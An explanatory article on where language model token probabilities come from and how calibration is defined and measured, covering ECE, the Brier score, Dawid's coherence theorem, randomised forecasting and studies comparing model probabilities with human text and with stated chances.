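# Calibration of Language Model Probabilities and the High-Probability Region

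## Where a language model's probabilities come from

A language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on very large language models and write their replies by drawing one piece after another from these probabilities. Because answers and documents are made of such pieces, the model also implicitly assigns a probability to every answer and document it could produce. How much people can rely on these probabilities depends on their calibration, which means roughly that things given a probability of 70% happen 70% of the time. Sets of outputs can be tested in the same way, for example by collecting the most probable outputs until their probabilities add up to 90% and checking whether the true outcome lies in this high-probability region 90% of the time.

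Users normally see only the model's text. Anyone who wants a probability for an answer has to choose a method of getting one, and different methods often give different probabilities for the same answer.

### Tokens, scores and temperature

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, often with a space attached. In English most tokens correspond roughly to words, while in other languages they tend to be smaller. In the widely used textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) count 27 tokens in the twelve-word German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy. Each model has a fixed list of tokens, called its vocabulary. The two open Swiss models described in *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) have a vocabulary with 131,072 text tokens. The context is all the text the model uses to predict the next token: the developer's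 instructions, the user's question, and the reply so far. In Apertus 1.5, the context can be up to 262,144 tokens long.

For a given context, the model's neural network computes a score for each token in the vocabulary. These scores, or logits, can be any positive or negative numbers. A function called the softmax turns them into probabilities. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, then divides each result by the total, so that the results add up to 1:

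p(token) = exp(score of token) / sum of exp(score) over the whole vocabulary

The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. A token whose score is one point higher than another's gets about 2.7 times the probability. No token gets a probability of exactly zero.

Suppose the context is the question "Who wrote *The Origin of Species*?", followed by a cue for an answer, and the vocabulary has only four tokens. The scores here are invented.

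| Next token | Score | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charles | 2 | 86.5% | 64.4% | 45.5% |
| Darwin | 1 | 11.7% | 23.7% | 27.6% |
| Alfred | 0 | 1.6% | 8.7% | 16.7% |
| The | −1 | 0.2% | 3.2% | 10.2% |

The middle column shows the plain softmax. The columns on either side show the softmax after dividing every score by a number called the temperature. A temperature below 1 sharpens the distribution by increasing the differences between scores, while a temperature above 1 flattens it. The ranking of the tokens stays the same. As the temperature approaches zero, nearly all the probability moves to the top token, and generation becomes "greedy", meaning that the program always picks the most likely token.

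Whoever runs the model chooses the temperature, which changes the probabilities without changing the network. So a phrase like "the model's probability for Charles" is incomplete without a temperature. If none is given, the convention is temperature 1, the setting at which developers ordinarily train the model. Deployed systems often sample at a lower temperature because, as Jurafsky and Martin explain, the odd tokens at the bottom of the distribution are individually improbable but so numerous that together they come up often enough to spoil sentences.

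### From single tokens to whole texts

The probability of a whole text follows from the chain rule of probability: multiply the probability of the first token by that of the second given the first, then by that of the third given the first two, and so on. In symbols, for a context c and three tokens,

p(w1, w2, w3 | c) = p(w1 | c) × p(w2 | c, w1) × p(w3 | c, w1, w2)

The answer "Charles Darwin" has three tokens, because a real model's vocabulary also includes a marker that ends the text. Suppose "Charles" has probability 0.64, as in the table, "Darwin" has probability 0.95 after "Charles", and the end marker has probability 0.80 after "Charles Darwin", since the model could also continue with a date or a full stop. The whole answer then has probability 0.64 × 0.95 × 0.80, or about 0.49.

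That figure is the probability of one exact string. The answer "Darwin" means the same thing, and if the end marker follows it with probability 0.85, its probability is 0.24 × 0.85, or about 0.20. Replies that begin with "Charles Darwin" (0.61) or "Darwin" (0.24) all name the right man, and together they have probability 0.85. A long text has a very small probability even when nothing in it is surprising. For example, a hundred tokens with probability 0.9 each have a joint probability of less than 0.00003.

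For this reason researchers work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. The log loss of a prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and the log loss of a text is the average over its tokens. For "Charles Darwin" and its end marker, the three losses are 0.45, 0.05 and 0.22, and their average is 0.24. If the text had begun with "The", to which the model gave only 3%, the loss for that token would have been about 3.5. A lower loss is better, and the loss grows without limit as the probability given to the actual next token approaches zero.

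### How training sets the scores

The scores depend on the network's parameters, the adjustable numbers (billions in a large model) that developers set in stages. The first stage is pretraining on a huge body of text. At every position, the network computes a distribution over the next token, and the training program calculates the log loss of the actual next token. The program then adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the average loss. At this stage, the network's context is always the true preceding text, not its own predictions. *Controllable AI* (Amo Alonso and Pavone, 2026) describes the general aim of generative models as approximating the distribution that the data came from. Pretraining produces a base model. The first version of Apertus was trained on 15 trillion tokens, and version 1.5 added roughly 4 trillion for the smaller model and 2 trillion for the larger.

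A base model continues text, and text that contains a question doesn't always go on to answer it. Supervised fine-tuning addresses this by training the model on examples of instructions with good responses. The text portion of the Apertus 1.5 data has about 3.7 million such examples. The model is still trained to minimize log loss, now on the tokens of the response. According to RLHF Book's *Lecture 1*, this stage gets the model to answer in a question-and-answer format, and often to repeat specific token sequences.

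Developers may next train the model on preferences, using examples that each contain a prompt and two answers, one marked as better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they fit a separate reward model to these comparisons. They then have the language model write its own answers and adjust it toward those the reward model scores highly. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, uses RLHF with a ready-made reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO), as *OLMo-Detect* (2026) explains, needs no reward model. It trains the language model directly on the pairs, raising the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one.

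The preferences can come from a language model instead of people. For the larger Apertus model, Xu and colleagues had another language model grade answers from one to five, then paired the best answer to each prompt with the worst. They calculated each grade from token probabilities, averaging the five possible ratings weighted by the probability the grading model gave each one.

Developers can use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards when a program can check the answer. Software compares a mathematical result with the known solution, or runs the model's code against tests, and the reward depends on whether the answer passes. Apertus 1.5 went through this stage before the preference stage, whereas the recipe in *OLMo-Detect* puts it last. A model that has gone through any of these later stages is an instruction-tuned model. Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning score the probability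 of each token in a given text. Reinforcement learning instead rewards answers the model has produced, and a pass-or-fail reward does not compare a token's probability with how often that token occurs.

### Three ways to obtain a probability

The most direct way to measure a model's confidence is to read its token probabilities. Multiple-choice questions make this easy because each answer is a single letter. In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) take the probabilities of A, B, C and D at the point where the answer should appear, divide each by their sum, and use the largest result as the model's confidence.

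*Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models under the Multiple-Choice Setting* (He, Cui and colleagues, 2023) splits the probability of a reply into the probability of its format and the probability of the answer given that format. A base model may put most of its probability on openings that are not letters. If A has a probability of 0.12 and the other three letters share 0.03, A's raw probability suggests little confidence in the answer, but dividing it by the four letters' total of 0.15 gives 0.80.

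One can score a free-form answer by multiplying its token probabilities, but long answers then score low just because they are long. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) uses the geometric mean of the token probabilities instead. For "Charles Darwin" with its end marker, the geometric mean is 0.79, while the product is 0.49. The mean makes answers of different lengths comparable, but it is no longer the probability of any particular event.

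Both figures still depend on how a claim is worded. *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) points out that token probabilities describe uncertainty over ways of expressing a claim, while people usually want the uncertainty about the claim itself. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (Dixon, 2026) illustrates this with a medical assessment in which "urgent review" and "immediate escalation" mean the same thing. One prompt might give "urgent review" a probability of 0.45 and "immediate escalation" 0.15, while a rewording with the same information might give them 0.20 and 0.40. The most likely phrase changes, but the total probability of the shared meaning is 0.60 in both cases.

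The context also strongly affects the probabilities a model assigns. Kim and Kang held each answer fixed and changed only the text before it, across five instruction-tuned models and four sets of questions. The mean token score was 0.149 when the answer followed a bare question and 0.732 when it followed the original prompt, which had produced the answer and also asked for a confidence figure. Some of that rise is expected, since the model had chosen those words in response to that prompt.

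Models that write out their reasoning before they answer add a further complication. The probability of an answer to a question is then an average over all the lines of reasoning the model might have written:

p(answer | question) = sum over reasonings r of p(r | question) × p(answer | question, r)

Reading the probabilities of the answer's tokens at the end of one reasoning text gives only the last factor, the answer's probability given that text. In vision-language models, which take images as well as text, *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) found that this probability rose during reasoning at almost the same rate for right and wrong answers. It reflected commitment to the reasoning already written. Reading the first token's probability before any reasoning does not solve this, because it is not the probability of the answer the model eventually gives, as *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*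 (2026) notes.

Sampling many answers and counting them avoids this problem, since each sample includes its own reasoning. It also works for commercial models whose owners do not disclose token probabilities. Terranova and colleagues ask each question ten times and calculate the share of the most frequent answer. Ten samples give a coarse estimate. If the true share is 0.85, the standard error is about 11 percentage points.

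For open-ended answers, someone must also decide which replies count as the same. *The First Token Knows* (2026) uses both string matching and a second model that tests whether two answers imply each other. It samples at temperature 0.7, which in the Darwin example would raise the probability of "Charles" from 0.64 to 0.76, so the count would estimate a sharper distribution than the one at temperature 1.

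Another method is to ask the model for a probability. Kim and Kang request a best guess and a probability between 0 and 1 that the guess is correct. The model generates this number token by token, like any other text, and no mechanism ties it to the probabilities of the answer's tokens. Terranova and colleagues observed that the stated percentages clustered at multiples of five. Asking for a probability can also change the answer. In *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026), prompts with and without a request for a confidence figure led to the same option on only 73% of multiple-choice questions in African languages.

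On the Darwin question, the token probabilities give 0.49 for the answer "Charles Darwin". Ten samples at temperature 1 would contain that exact answer about five times, but eight or nine of them would name Darwin in some form, a probability of about 0.85. If asked how confident it is, the model might write 99%. These figures differ without any error in measurement, because 0.49 is the probability of one string, 0.85 is the probability of a claim in any wording, and 99% is text the model generated. The 0.49 doesn't mean that the model would name someone else about half the time.

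Real models also produce such splits. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) describes asking DeepSeek-V3.1 whether looking straight ahead or looking into sunlight helps bring on a sneeze that won't come. Repeated samples agreed on sunlight, the correct answer, so counting them gave high confidence. But the model had hedged its answer with phrases such as "I think", and a method that scores the wording gave much lower confidence. The researchers selected this case as a failure of their method, so it doesn't show how often the two measures disagree. A single question also can't show which number deserved more trust, since a correct answer is consistent with both 60% and 95% confidence. Finding out requires checking how often answers at each confidence level are correct across many questions.

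## What it means for probabilities to be calibrated

Meteorologists were checking forecasts for calibration long before language models existed. They take all the days on which a forecaster put the chance of rain at 30% and count how many were wet. The forecaster is calibrated if about 30% were, and if the forecaster's other percentages match the outcomes in the same way. The statistician Dawid noted in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) that experienced weather forecasters do well on the whole. Pundits do much worse, according to the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whom Foster and Vohra quote in *Calibration* (2011) on ten-year forecasts from 1985 to 2005. Optimists gave a 65% chance to rosy scenarios that came true 15% of the time, and pessimists gave a 70% chance to bleak ones that came true 12% of the time.

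### Three definitions

A rain forecast has two outcomes, so one probability describes it fully. A question with several possible answers needs a probability for each, and definitions of calibration differ in how many of those probabilities must match observed frequencies. Let q be the model's list of probabilities for one question, q_k the probability it gives to answer k, and Y the true answer. P is the frequency over all the questions in the test.

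Top-answer calibration concerns only the largest probability in each list. Among questions where that probability is c, the top answer must be right a fraction c of the time:

P(Y = top answer | largest probability = c) = c

Per-class calibration applies the same condition to each possible answer separately, whether or not it came top. (A "class" is an answer that recurs from case to case, such as a particular token or diagnosis.)

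P(Y = k | q_k = c) = c, for every answer k

Full calibration concerns the whole list. Among questions with the same list q, the true answers must follow that list:

P(Y = k | q) = q_k, for every answer k

Both kinds of calibration have several names. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) gives "confidence" and "top-label" calibration as names for the top-answer kind, and "joint", "canonical" and "strong" for the full kind. Machine-learning researchers often call a model "perfectly calibrated" when only its top answers are calibrated. *Evaluating model calibration in classification* (Vaicenavicius, Widmann and colleagues, 2019) describes this usage as a source of confusion.

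A model's top answers can be calibrated while the rest of its distribution is badly wrong. Suppose a model gives the probabilities (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) to answers A, B and C on every question in a set, and the answers are correct with frequencies (0.6, 0.1, 0.3). The top answer is given a probability of 60% and is right 60% of the time, so it is perfectly calibrated. But B is correct a third as often as predicted, and C three times as often. This also makes the high-probability region inaccurate. The smallest set with a predicted probability of at least 90% is A and B, but it contains the correct answer only 70% of the time.

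Per-class calibration would expose that error, but it is still weaker than full calibration. For example, Vaicenavicius and colleagues constructed a model that makes six equally common predictions. When it predicts (0.1, 0.6, 0.3), the true frequencies are (0, 0.7, 0.3), and when it predicts (0.3, 0.6, 0.1), they are (0.4, 0.5, 0.1). The middle answer gets 60% in both cases but is correct 70% of the time in the first and 50% in the second, which averages to 60%. The other probabilities average out in the same way, so the model passes both the top-answer and per-class tests even though all six predictions are wrong. According to the survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021), per-class calibration doesn't guarantee top-answer calibration either. It fails to in rare cases where an answer's errors when it ranks first cancel out its errors at the same probability when it doesn't.

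The less likely answers matter most when they call for different actions. Vaicenavicius and colleagues imagine a self-driving car whose software gives a 90% probability that an image contains no living thing. Whether the other 10% is on "person" or "animal" makes a difference, but a calibration test of only the top answer can't distinguish the two.

A language model with a vocabulary of over a hundred thousand tokens almost never produces the same distribution in two different contexts, so there are no groups of identical predictions to count. Most tests of language models therefore check only the top answer. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, for example, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) group a model's sampled replies by meaning, take the share of the most common meaning as the confidence, and check how often that meaning is correct.

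### Measuring the error

Suppose a model answers 200 questions. It gives 100 of its answers a probability of 90%, and 70 of those are right. It gives the other 100 a probability of 60%, and 60 of those are right. A reliability diagram plots predicted probability on the horizontal axis against the share of right answers on the vertical axis. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. The point for the 60% answers is on the diagonal, but the point for the 90% answers is 20 percentage points below it, which indicates overconfidence. A gap that size is unlikely to be due to chance, because a calibrated model would get about 90 of those 100 answers right, with a standard deviation of 3.

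Expected calibration error (ECE) turns the diagram into one number. It is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of answers in each group:

ECE = sum over groups of (answers in group / all answers) × |accuracy − average confidence|

In the example this is 0.5 × |0.70 − 0.90| + 0.5 × |0.60 − 0.60| = 0.10.

A model's probabilities take many values, so researchers group them into bins, often ten of equal width. Wide bins can hide errors in opposite directions because the errors cancel out. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 answers right at 60% confidence and 70 of 100 right at 90% confidence. Each group is off by 20 points, so with separate bins the ECE is 0.20. With all 200 answers in one bin, the average confidence and the accuracy are both 75%, so the ECE is zero. Vaicenavicius and colleagues proved more generally that, with fixed bins, the measured error converges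 to a value no higher than the true error as the amount of data grows.

Bins with few answers distort ECE in the other direction, making it too high. If a perfectly calibrated model gives 70% to each of ten answers, the share that are correct will still differ from 70% by about 11 percentage points on average. ECE uses the absolute size of each gap, so these chance differences don't cancel out across bins.

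How much the choice of bins matters depends on the data. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) computed the ECE of the same confidence scores under five binning rules and got values from 0.133 to 0.156. Two corrected versions of the scores did better than the original under every rule, and the ranking of the three versions stayed the same. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) found relative differences of up to about 13% between 10 and 20 bins when GPT-5.2 stated its confidence on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test. Most of the model's stated confidences fell on a few values such as 95 and 100, so a small shift in a bin's boundary could move many answers at once.

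Calibration estimates are less sensitive to the number of bins when each bin holds the same number of answers, according to *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* (2021). Even so, *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) notes that no method can guarantee a good estimate of a version of ECE based on squared gaps from a finite sample without further assumptions.

Vaicenavicius and colleagues therefore advise against directly comparing two models' ECEs, since the bias may differ between them. They suggest simulating a calibrated model's record instead. A program randomly marks each answer "right" or "wrong" using the model's own probability, then computes the ECE of the simulated record. It repeats this many times. If the real ECE is larger than nearly all the simulated ones, the model is probably miscalibrated. When they tried this on a small image classifier during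 training, the versions with the lowest log loss quite consistently failed the test.

An ECE also depends on which probabilities it includes. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) points out that the original definition did not specify how to handle multiple classes, and that the common practice is to score only the top answer. *Full-ECE* (2024) gives a class-wise formula that computes a separate ECE for each possible answer and averages them. For the model that predicts (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) where the truth is (0.6, 0.1, 0.3), the top-answer ECE is 0 and the class-wise ECE is (0 + 0.2 + 0.2) / 3, or about 0.13. Averaging over classes can hide errors when a language model has a large vocabulary. If the same two errors occurred in a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens and every other token were calibrated, the class-wise ECE would be about 0.000003.

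### Accuracy, sharpness and the Brier score

A low calibration error doesn't imply that a forecaster knows much. The Alignment Forum's *Calibration* page compares a person who is 60% confident and right 60% of the time with one who is 99% confident and right 90% of the time. The second is more accurate but worse calibrated.

In the example with 200 answers, 130 (65%) were right. A program that gave every answer a confidence of 65% would have an ECE of zero, but its confidence scores would not help tell right answers from wrong ones. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) similarly warns that uniformly high confidence can give a deceptively low ECE when accuracy is high.

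The constant forecast lacks sharpness, which is how concentrated the predicted probabilities are near 0% or 100%, whether or not they are right. A model that gave 99% to all 200 answers would be very sharp but off by 34 points. Users want probabilities that are as sharp as possible while staying calibrated.

The Brier score takes account of both. It is the average squared difference between the probability c and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. If an event's true probability is p and a forecaster reports c, the expected score is

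(c − p)² + p(1 − p)

which is smallest when c equals p. A score with this property, that the forecaster does best on average by reporting the true probability, is a proper scoring rule. Log loss is another. ECE is not one, since a forecaster can get a perfect ECE by reporting the base rate and withholding everything else.

Over a whole record, the Brier score splits exactly into two parts when the groups consist of identical forecasts. The calibration term is the average squared gap between each group's forecast and its actual frequency. The refinement term is the average of f(1 − f), where f is a group's actual frequency, and it is low when a group contains nearly all successes or nearly all failures. For the 200 answers, the possibilities compare as follows:

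| Confidence given | Calibration | Refinement | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 60%, as before | 0.0200 | 0.2250 | 0.2450 |
| 65% for every answer | 0 | 0.2275 | 0.2275 |
| 70% and 60% | 0 | 0.2250 | 0.2250 |

The original model scores worse than the constant forecast. It sorts the answers into a more accurate group and a less accurate one, but their accuracy differs by only ten percentage points, and the gain from sorting is much smaller than the penalty for overconfidence. Correcting the 90% forecasts to 70% removes the penalty and keeps the sorting.

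A miscalibrated forecaster can have a better Brier score than a calibrated one by better separating days with different outcomes. In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2023) imagine a place where it rains every other day. Someone who always forecasts 50% is calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.25. Someone who forecasts 75% on the wet days and 25% on the dry ones is miscalibrated, but has a lower, and therefore better, score of 0.0625 and is far more useful. They conclude that the Brier score is a better test of expertise than calibration alone. They also show that one can repair forecasts as they are made by replacing each with the frequency of rain on earlier days that had the same forecast. In the long run, this lowers the Brier score by at least the calibration term of the original forecasts.

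A model can have a good Brier score and still be poorly calibrated, because the score combines calibration with refinement. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) reports that LLaMA-3 had its worst ECE in Chinese, at 42%, but nearly its best Brier score among languages other than English. Its Chinese answers were mostly wrong. The refinement term is very low when nearly all answers are wrong, so the Brier score was good despite the large gap between confidence and accuracy.

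### Why a coherent forecaster expects to be calibrated

These measures all compare forecasts with results. Dawid asked what forecasters should expect of their own calibration before the results are in. He assumed a coherent forecaster, one whose probabilities obey the laws of probability, so no combination of bets the forecaster considers fair can guarantee the forecaster a loss. Each day this forecaster gives a probability of rain for the next day, based on everything observed so far, including the outcomes of earlier forecasts.

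A rule for picking which days to check may use the date, past weather or the forecast itself, but it must decide whether to include a day before that day's weather is known. Dawid proved that if any such rule picks infinitely many days, the forecaster must assign probability 1 to the claim that the difference between the average forecast on those days and the actual share of rainy days shrinks to zero. Picking the days with forecasts very close to 30% gives ordinary calibration at 30%.

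The proof uses the daily error, which is the outcome (1 or 0) minus the forecast. The forecast is the forecaster's probability given everything known the day before, so the error's expected value given that information is zero under the forecaster's own probabilities. The running total of errors therefore behaves like a gambler's winnings in a fair game. It typically strays from zero by no more than about the square root of the number of days, so the average error tends to zero.

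Dawid found this result troubling. Suppose a forecaster gives a median for each day's maximum temperature, and 80% of the days turn out hotter. A coherent forecaster has to treat those days as tosses of a fair coin and attribute the record to an extraordinary run of luck. Adjusting the next forecast to correct for past errors would be incoherent, because the forecaster already knew the record when choosing the original number and would be giving the same event two different probabilities based on the same information. Dawid thought people should treat their probabilities as they would a statistical system for medical diagnosis, and change them when they plainly fail, even if the change is incoherent.

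Joseph Kadane, in a comment printed with Dawid's paper, accepted the theorem but disputed its significance. Coherence requires only that beliefs be consistent with each other. Someone who is certain that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day is coherent, but will soon be wrong. The theorem also depends on feedback. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, report that forecasters who don't learn the outcomes as they go should expect to be calibrated only if they regard the events as independent and exchangeable (meaning that their order makes no difference). A person answering a list of general-knowledge questions might reasonably doubt the independence, since one mistaken idea of how much they know could affect every answer.

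In *Failure of Calibration Is Typical* (2013), Belot objects more strongly that the Bayesian account of rationality requires forecasters to be certain they will succeed at a task even if they know they would fail on most of the possible sequences. This certainty comes from the forecasters' own probabilities, so it gives an outsider no evidence that the forecasts are good.

The same distinction applies to language models. A model's token probabilities combine by the chain rule into one consistent distribution over texts. In text sampled from the model at temperature 1, tokens with a predicted probability of 30% will appear about 30% of the time, even if the model is badly trained. Finding out whether this also holds for text written by people requires comparing the model's predictions with such text.

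### Defeating a forecaster, and the randomised reply

For any fixed method of turning past weather into a probability, it is easy to construct a sequence on which the forecasts fail. Suppose it snows whenever the forecast is below 50% and stays dry otherwise. The one-page proof in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (Oakes, 1985) uses a less extreme sequence to settle a question Dawid had left open. On days with a forecast of x, it snows with some probability other than x, and the observed frequency approaches that other value. So no coherent forecaster is calibrated on every possible sequence.

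Belot showed that the sequences on which a given forecaster is miscalibrated are typical in a topological sense. A game illustrates this. Two players take turns adding as many days as they like to an endless sequence. One wants the forecaster to be calibrated. The other wants it to be miscalibrated, and can always win by contradicting the forecasts on each turn until the average error is back up to at least a quarter. Cisewski, Kadane and colleagues reply in *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences* that this topological standard is self-defeating, because it requires extreme prior opinions about how observed frequencies behave in the long run. Topological typicality also doesn't measure frequency, so Belot's proof doesn't make it likely that actual weather or text will contradict its forecasts.

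The opponent's advantage comes from knowing the forecast. Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, proved that a forecaster who may choose forecasts partly at random can be calibrated on any sequence of outcomes. Their later survey gives a short proof that treats forecasting as a game against Nature, the opponent who picks the weather. If Nature had to reveal its method first, including any probabilities it uses, the forecaster could work out the chance of rain each day, round it to the nearest percentage point, and be calibrated to within about the rounding error over a long enough period. The minimax theorem of game theory says that in a finite game of this kind, where both sides may randomise, neither gains on average from learning the other's method first. Some randomised method therefore keeps the expected calibration error just as small without knowing Nature's method.

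Belot notes that randomising helps only if Nature has to settle the day's weather before seeing the probability the forecaster draws.

A forecaster using such a method needs no knowledge of meteorology. Foster and Vohra describe a theorem by Alvaro Sandroni that extends the problem beyond calibration. If a test reaches a verdict after a finite number of days, and a forecaster who reports the true probabilities is very likely to pass it, then someone who knows nothing about the weather can be just as likely to pass by randomising suitably. A good calibration record is therefore weak evidence of expertise when forecasters know the test and see each outcome before making the next forecast. A language model with fixed parameters can't adapt in this way when it answers unrelated questions without learning the results. Such a model can more easily look calibrated without being informative by giving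 a probability close to the base rate every time.

### Which cases to count

All these definitions use frequencies over a group of cases, so a model can be calibrated on one group and not on another. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 70% to each of 1,000 answers, and 700 are right. Half the questions are about history, where it gets 90% right, and half are about chemistry, where it gets 50% right. The model is calibrated on the whole set, but underconfident in history and overconfident in chemistry. Nakkiran and colleagues write that their definition "depends crucially" on the distribution of test cases, and evaluate calibration separately on sets such as trivia questions and mathematical word problems.

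Checking calibration on more groups of days makes the test harder to pass. Foster and Vohra give the example of weather that repeats two dry days and two wet days forever, with a forecast of a 50% chance of rain every day. The forecast is calibrated over all days, over the odd-numbered days and over the even-numbered days. But it is not calibrated over the days that follow two dry days, because those are always wet. If each group held a single day, only a forecaster who was certain and right every day would pass.

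Dawid's theorem applies only to cases selected without looking at their outcomes. Questions can be grouped by subject, length or the model's confidence. But any model that ever gives a wrong answer some probability, even a perfectly calibrated one, would appear severely overconfident on a set made up only of questions it had already got wrong.

This restriction still leaves many possible groups. Some writers have hoped to single out the right one by collecting all the days that were alike in every relevant respect and calling the frequency of rain on them the true probability. Dawid doubted that forecasters would agree on which days those were. He later proved, in *Calibration-Based Empirical Probability* (1985), that any two series of forecasts that meet a suitably strict calibration criterion on the same sequence must agree in the long run. However, the values they agree on depend on the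 information the forecasts use. A forecaster who knows only the season and one who also has satellite pictures can both be calibrated and still give different chances of rain for tomorrow.

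## Calibrated to what: texts, correct answers or chances in the world

Calibration compares probabilities with frequencies, so anyone who tests it has to decide what to count. A language model's probability for a continuation can be compared with how often the continuation follows in real text, how often it is a correct answer, or how often the event it describes would happen if the prompt were true. Pretraining rewards only a match with text. Most users care about correct answers, but someone who asks for a simulated toss of a biased coin wants heads and tails to have the chances stated in the prompt.

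The three targets often agree. For example, "Paris" nearly always follows "The capital of France is", and it is the correct answer. The targets differ in the cases below, which use invented figures for the shares of writers.

| Prompt | Continuation | Writers who continue this way | Cases in which it is correct | Chance stated in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "How much of their brain do people use?" | "Ten per cent" | 70% | 0% | none |
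| "Name a prime number." | "7" | 30% | 100% | none |
| "This coin lands heads 70% of the time. The next toss came up" | "heads" | 85% | 70% | 70% |

The claim about the brain is a popular myth. A model that matched text perfectly would give it a probability of 70%, and more training on similar text would not lower that figure. The paper that introduced TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people answer wrongly, calls false answers like this one "imitative falsehoods". *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain* (2026) cites TruthfulQA to show that a wrong answer need not come from random guessing.

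Calibration about correct answers is measured over many questions, so one myth can't prove that a model is miscalibrated. Suppose 70% of writers agree on the answer to each of 100 questions, and a model matches them by giving each popular answer a probability of 70%. If the popular answer is right on 70 of the questions, the model is calibrated to correct answers as well as to text. If the popular answer is right on only 40, the model is overconfident by 30 points. A model calibrated to text is therefore calibrated to correct answers only where popular answers are right about as often as writers give them. A test made up of misconceptions can't measure whether this holds in general, because its makers picked questions whose popular answers are wrong.

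In the prime number example, the 30% reflects a choice among right answers, not doubt about whether 7 is prime. A test that treated the 30% as confidence would compare it with 100% accuracy and find a gap of 70 points. Grouping replies by meaning, as Nakkiran and colleagues do, doesn't help, because "7" and "11" mean different things. The probability that the model answers correctly is the sum of the probabilities of all the primes it might name. If that sum is 96%, with the rest on numbers such as 9, sampled answers will be right 96% of the time.

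For a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, the right probability for "heads" depends on the request. A model should give it 70% when forecasting or simulating a real toss, but nearly 100% when asked which side is more likely, because "heads" is then always the correct answer. The frequency of "heads" in written text may match neither figure, since an author who mentions a biased coin usually has a reason for choosing how it lands.

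### The spread of human continuations

Checking a model's probabilities against text one context at a time is difficult because most contexts occur only once, with a single continuation. *Predict the Next Word* (Ilia and Aziz, 2024) used other researchers' data, in which people guessed the next word at 2,687 points in 55 short English passages. About 40 people answered at each point, so the share who gave each word provides an estimate of how human continuations vary.

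Ilia and Aziz sampled words from each model and measured the total variation distance between its distribution and the human one. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no word in common. The average was 0.64 for GPT-2 Small, 0.61 for the far larger BLOOM and 0.76 for ChatGPT. GPT-2 did worst at the points where people disagreed most. When the researchers split the human answers at each point into two groups, the distance between the groups was 0.42, partly because each group had only about twenty answers. They estimated that GPT-2 would match this human level if they replaced about 60% of its distributions with human ones.

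ECE gave very different results. When the right answer was the next word in the passage, GPT-2 had an ECE of 0.02 and the human distribution had 0.14. When the right answer was the most common human answer, the human ECE rose to 0.60, because that answer is right every time by definition but only about 40% of people gave it on average. ECE counts the remaining 60 points as underconfidence, although they reflect real disagreement. To pass this test, a model would have to give 100% to the most common answer, which would misrepresent how much people disagree.

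GPT-2's ECE of 0.02 shows that its probabilities are close to right on average, but not that they are right in each context, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out across contexts, as they did for the history and chemistry questions. Ilia and Aziz advise against using ECE for language models, which is sound advice for anyone who wants the whole distribution to be right in each context.

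Their own standard also has a weakness, because readers guessing the next word may behave differently from authors writing it, and models train on what authors wrote. Ilia and Aziz fine-tuned GPT-2 on some of the passages and found no improvement (0.66), which they take as evidence that a mismatch between populations doesn't explain the gap. But authors wrote those passages too, so differences between readers and authors could still explain part of it. The three models are also several generations old.

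### Chances described in the prompt

*Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues, 2024) tests whether models' probabilities match the chances that a prompt implies. In one example, someone reaches blindly into a bag with 98 blue marbles and 99 red ones. Red should get a probability of just over 50%, but GPT-4o gave it 99.7%.

The researchers built 165,000 marble problems by combining five sentence templates, 300 pairs of numbers and 110 ordered pairs of colours. They added 33,600 short stories, such as lightning striking one of 17 spruces and 99 cedars, and 4,500 problems about drawing a whole number from a range in which each number is equally likely. They tested eight open models, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version, and four OpenAI models. The main results concern the instruction-tuned models, which the researchers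 had told to match the numbers, because the base models often gave much of their probability to words other than the two options.

The measure of error is the distance between the model's probabilities and the correct ones. When two options share all the probability, this distance is about 1.4 times the error in either option. On the marbles, GPT-4o scored 0.40, an average error of about 28 percentage points. The best model, GPT-3.5, scored 0.30. A fixed rule that gives 70% to whichever colour has more marbles scored 0.15, better than any model. On the stories, no model did better than a rule that gives 100% to the more numerous option.

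Most of the error came from models putting too much probability on one option, and the wording of the problem strongly affected which option they favoured. GPT-4o-mini put most of its probability on purple in all 100 problems that listed purple before white, including those with more white marbles. When white came first, it tended to favour the more numerous colour. Some other models preferred the option listed second. Lovering and colleagues also cite a study by Katherine Van Koevering and Jon Kleinberg in which models' coin flips favoured heads and the side mentioned first.

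Base models were also less well calibrated on the marble problems when one number was much more common in ordinary text than the other, with correlations between 0.55 and 0.71. For the four OpenAI models, the correlation had the opposite sign. Patterns learned from text can therefore distort a model's probabilities even in problems that need only a division. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and their scores may not hold for current ones.

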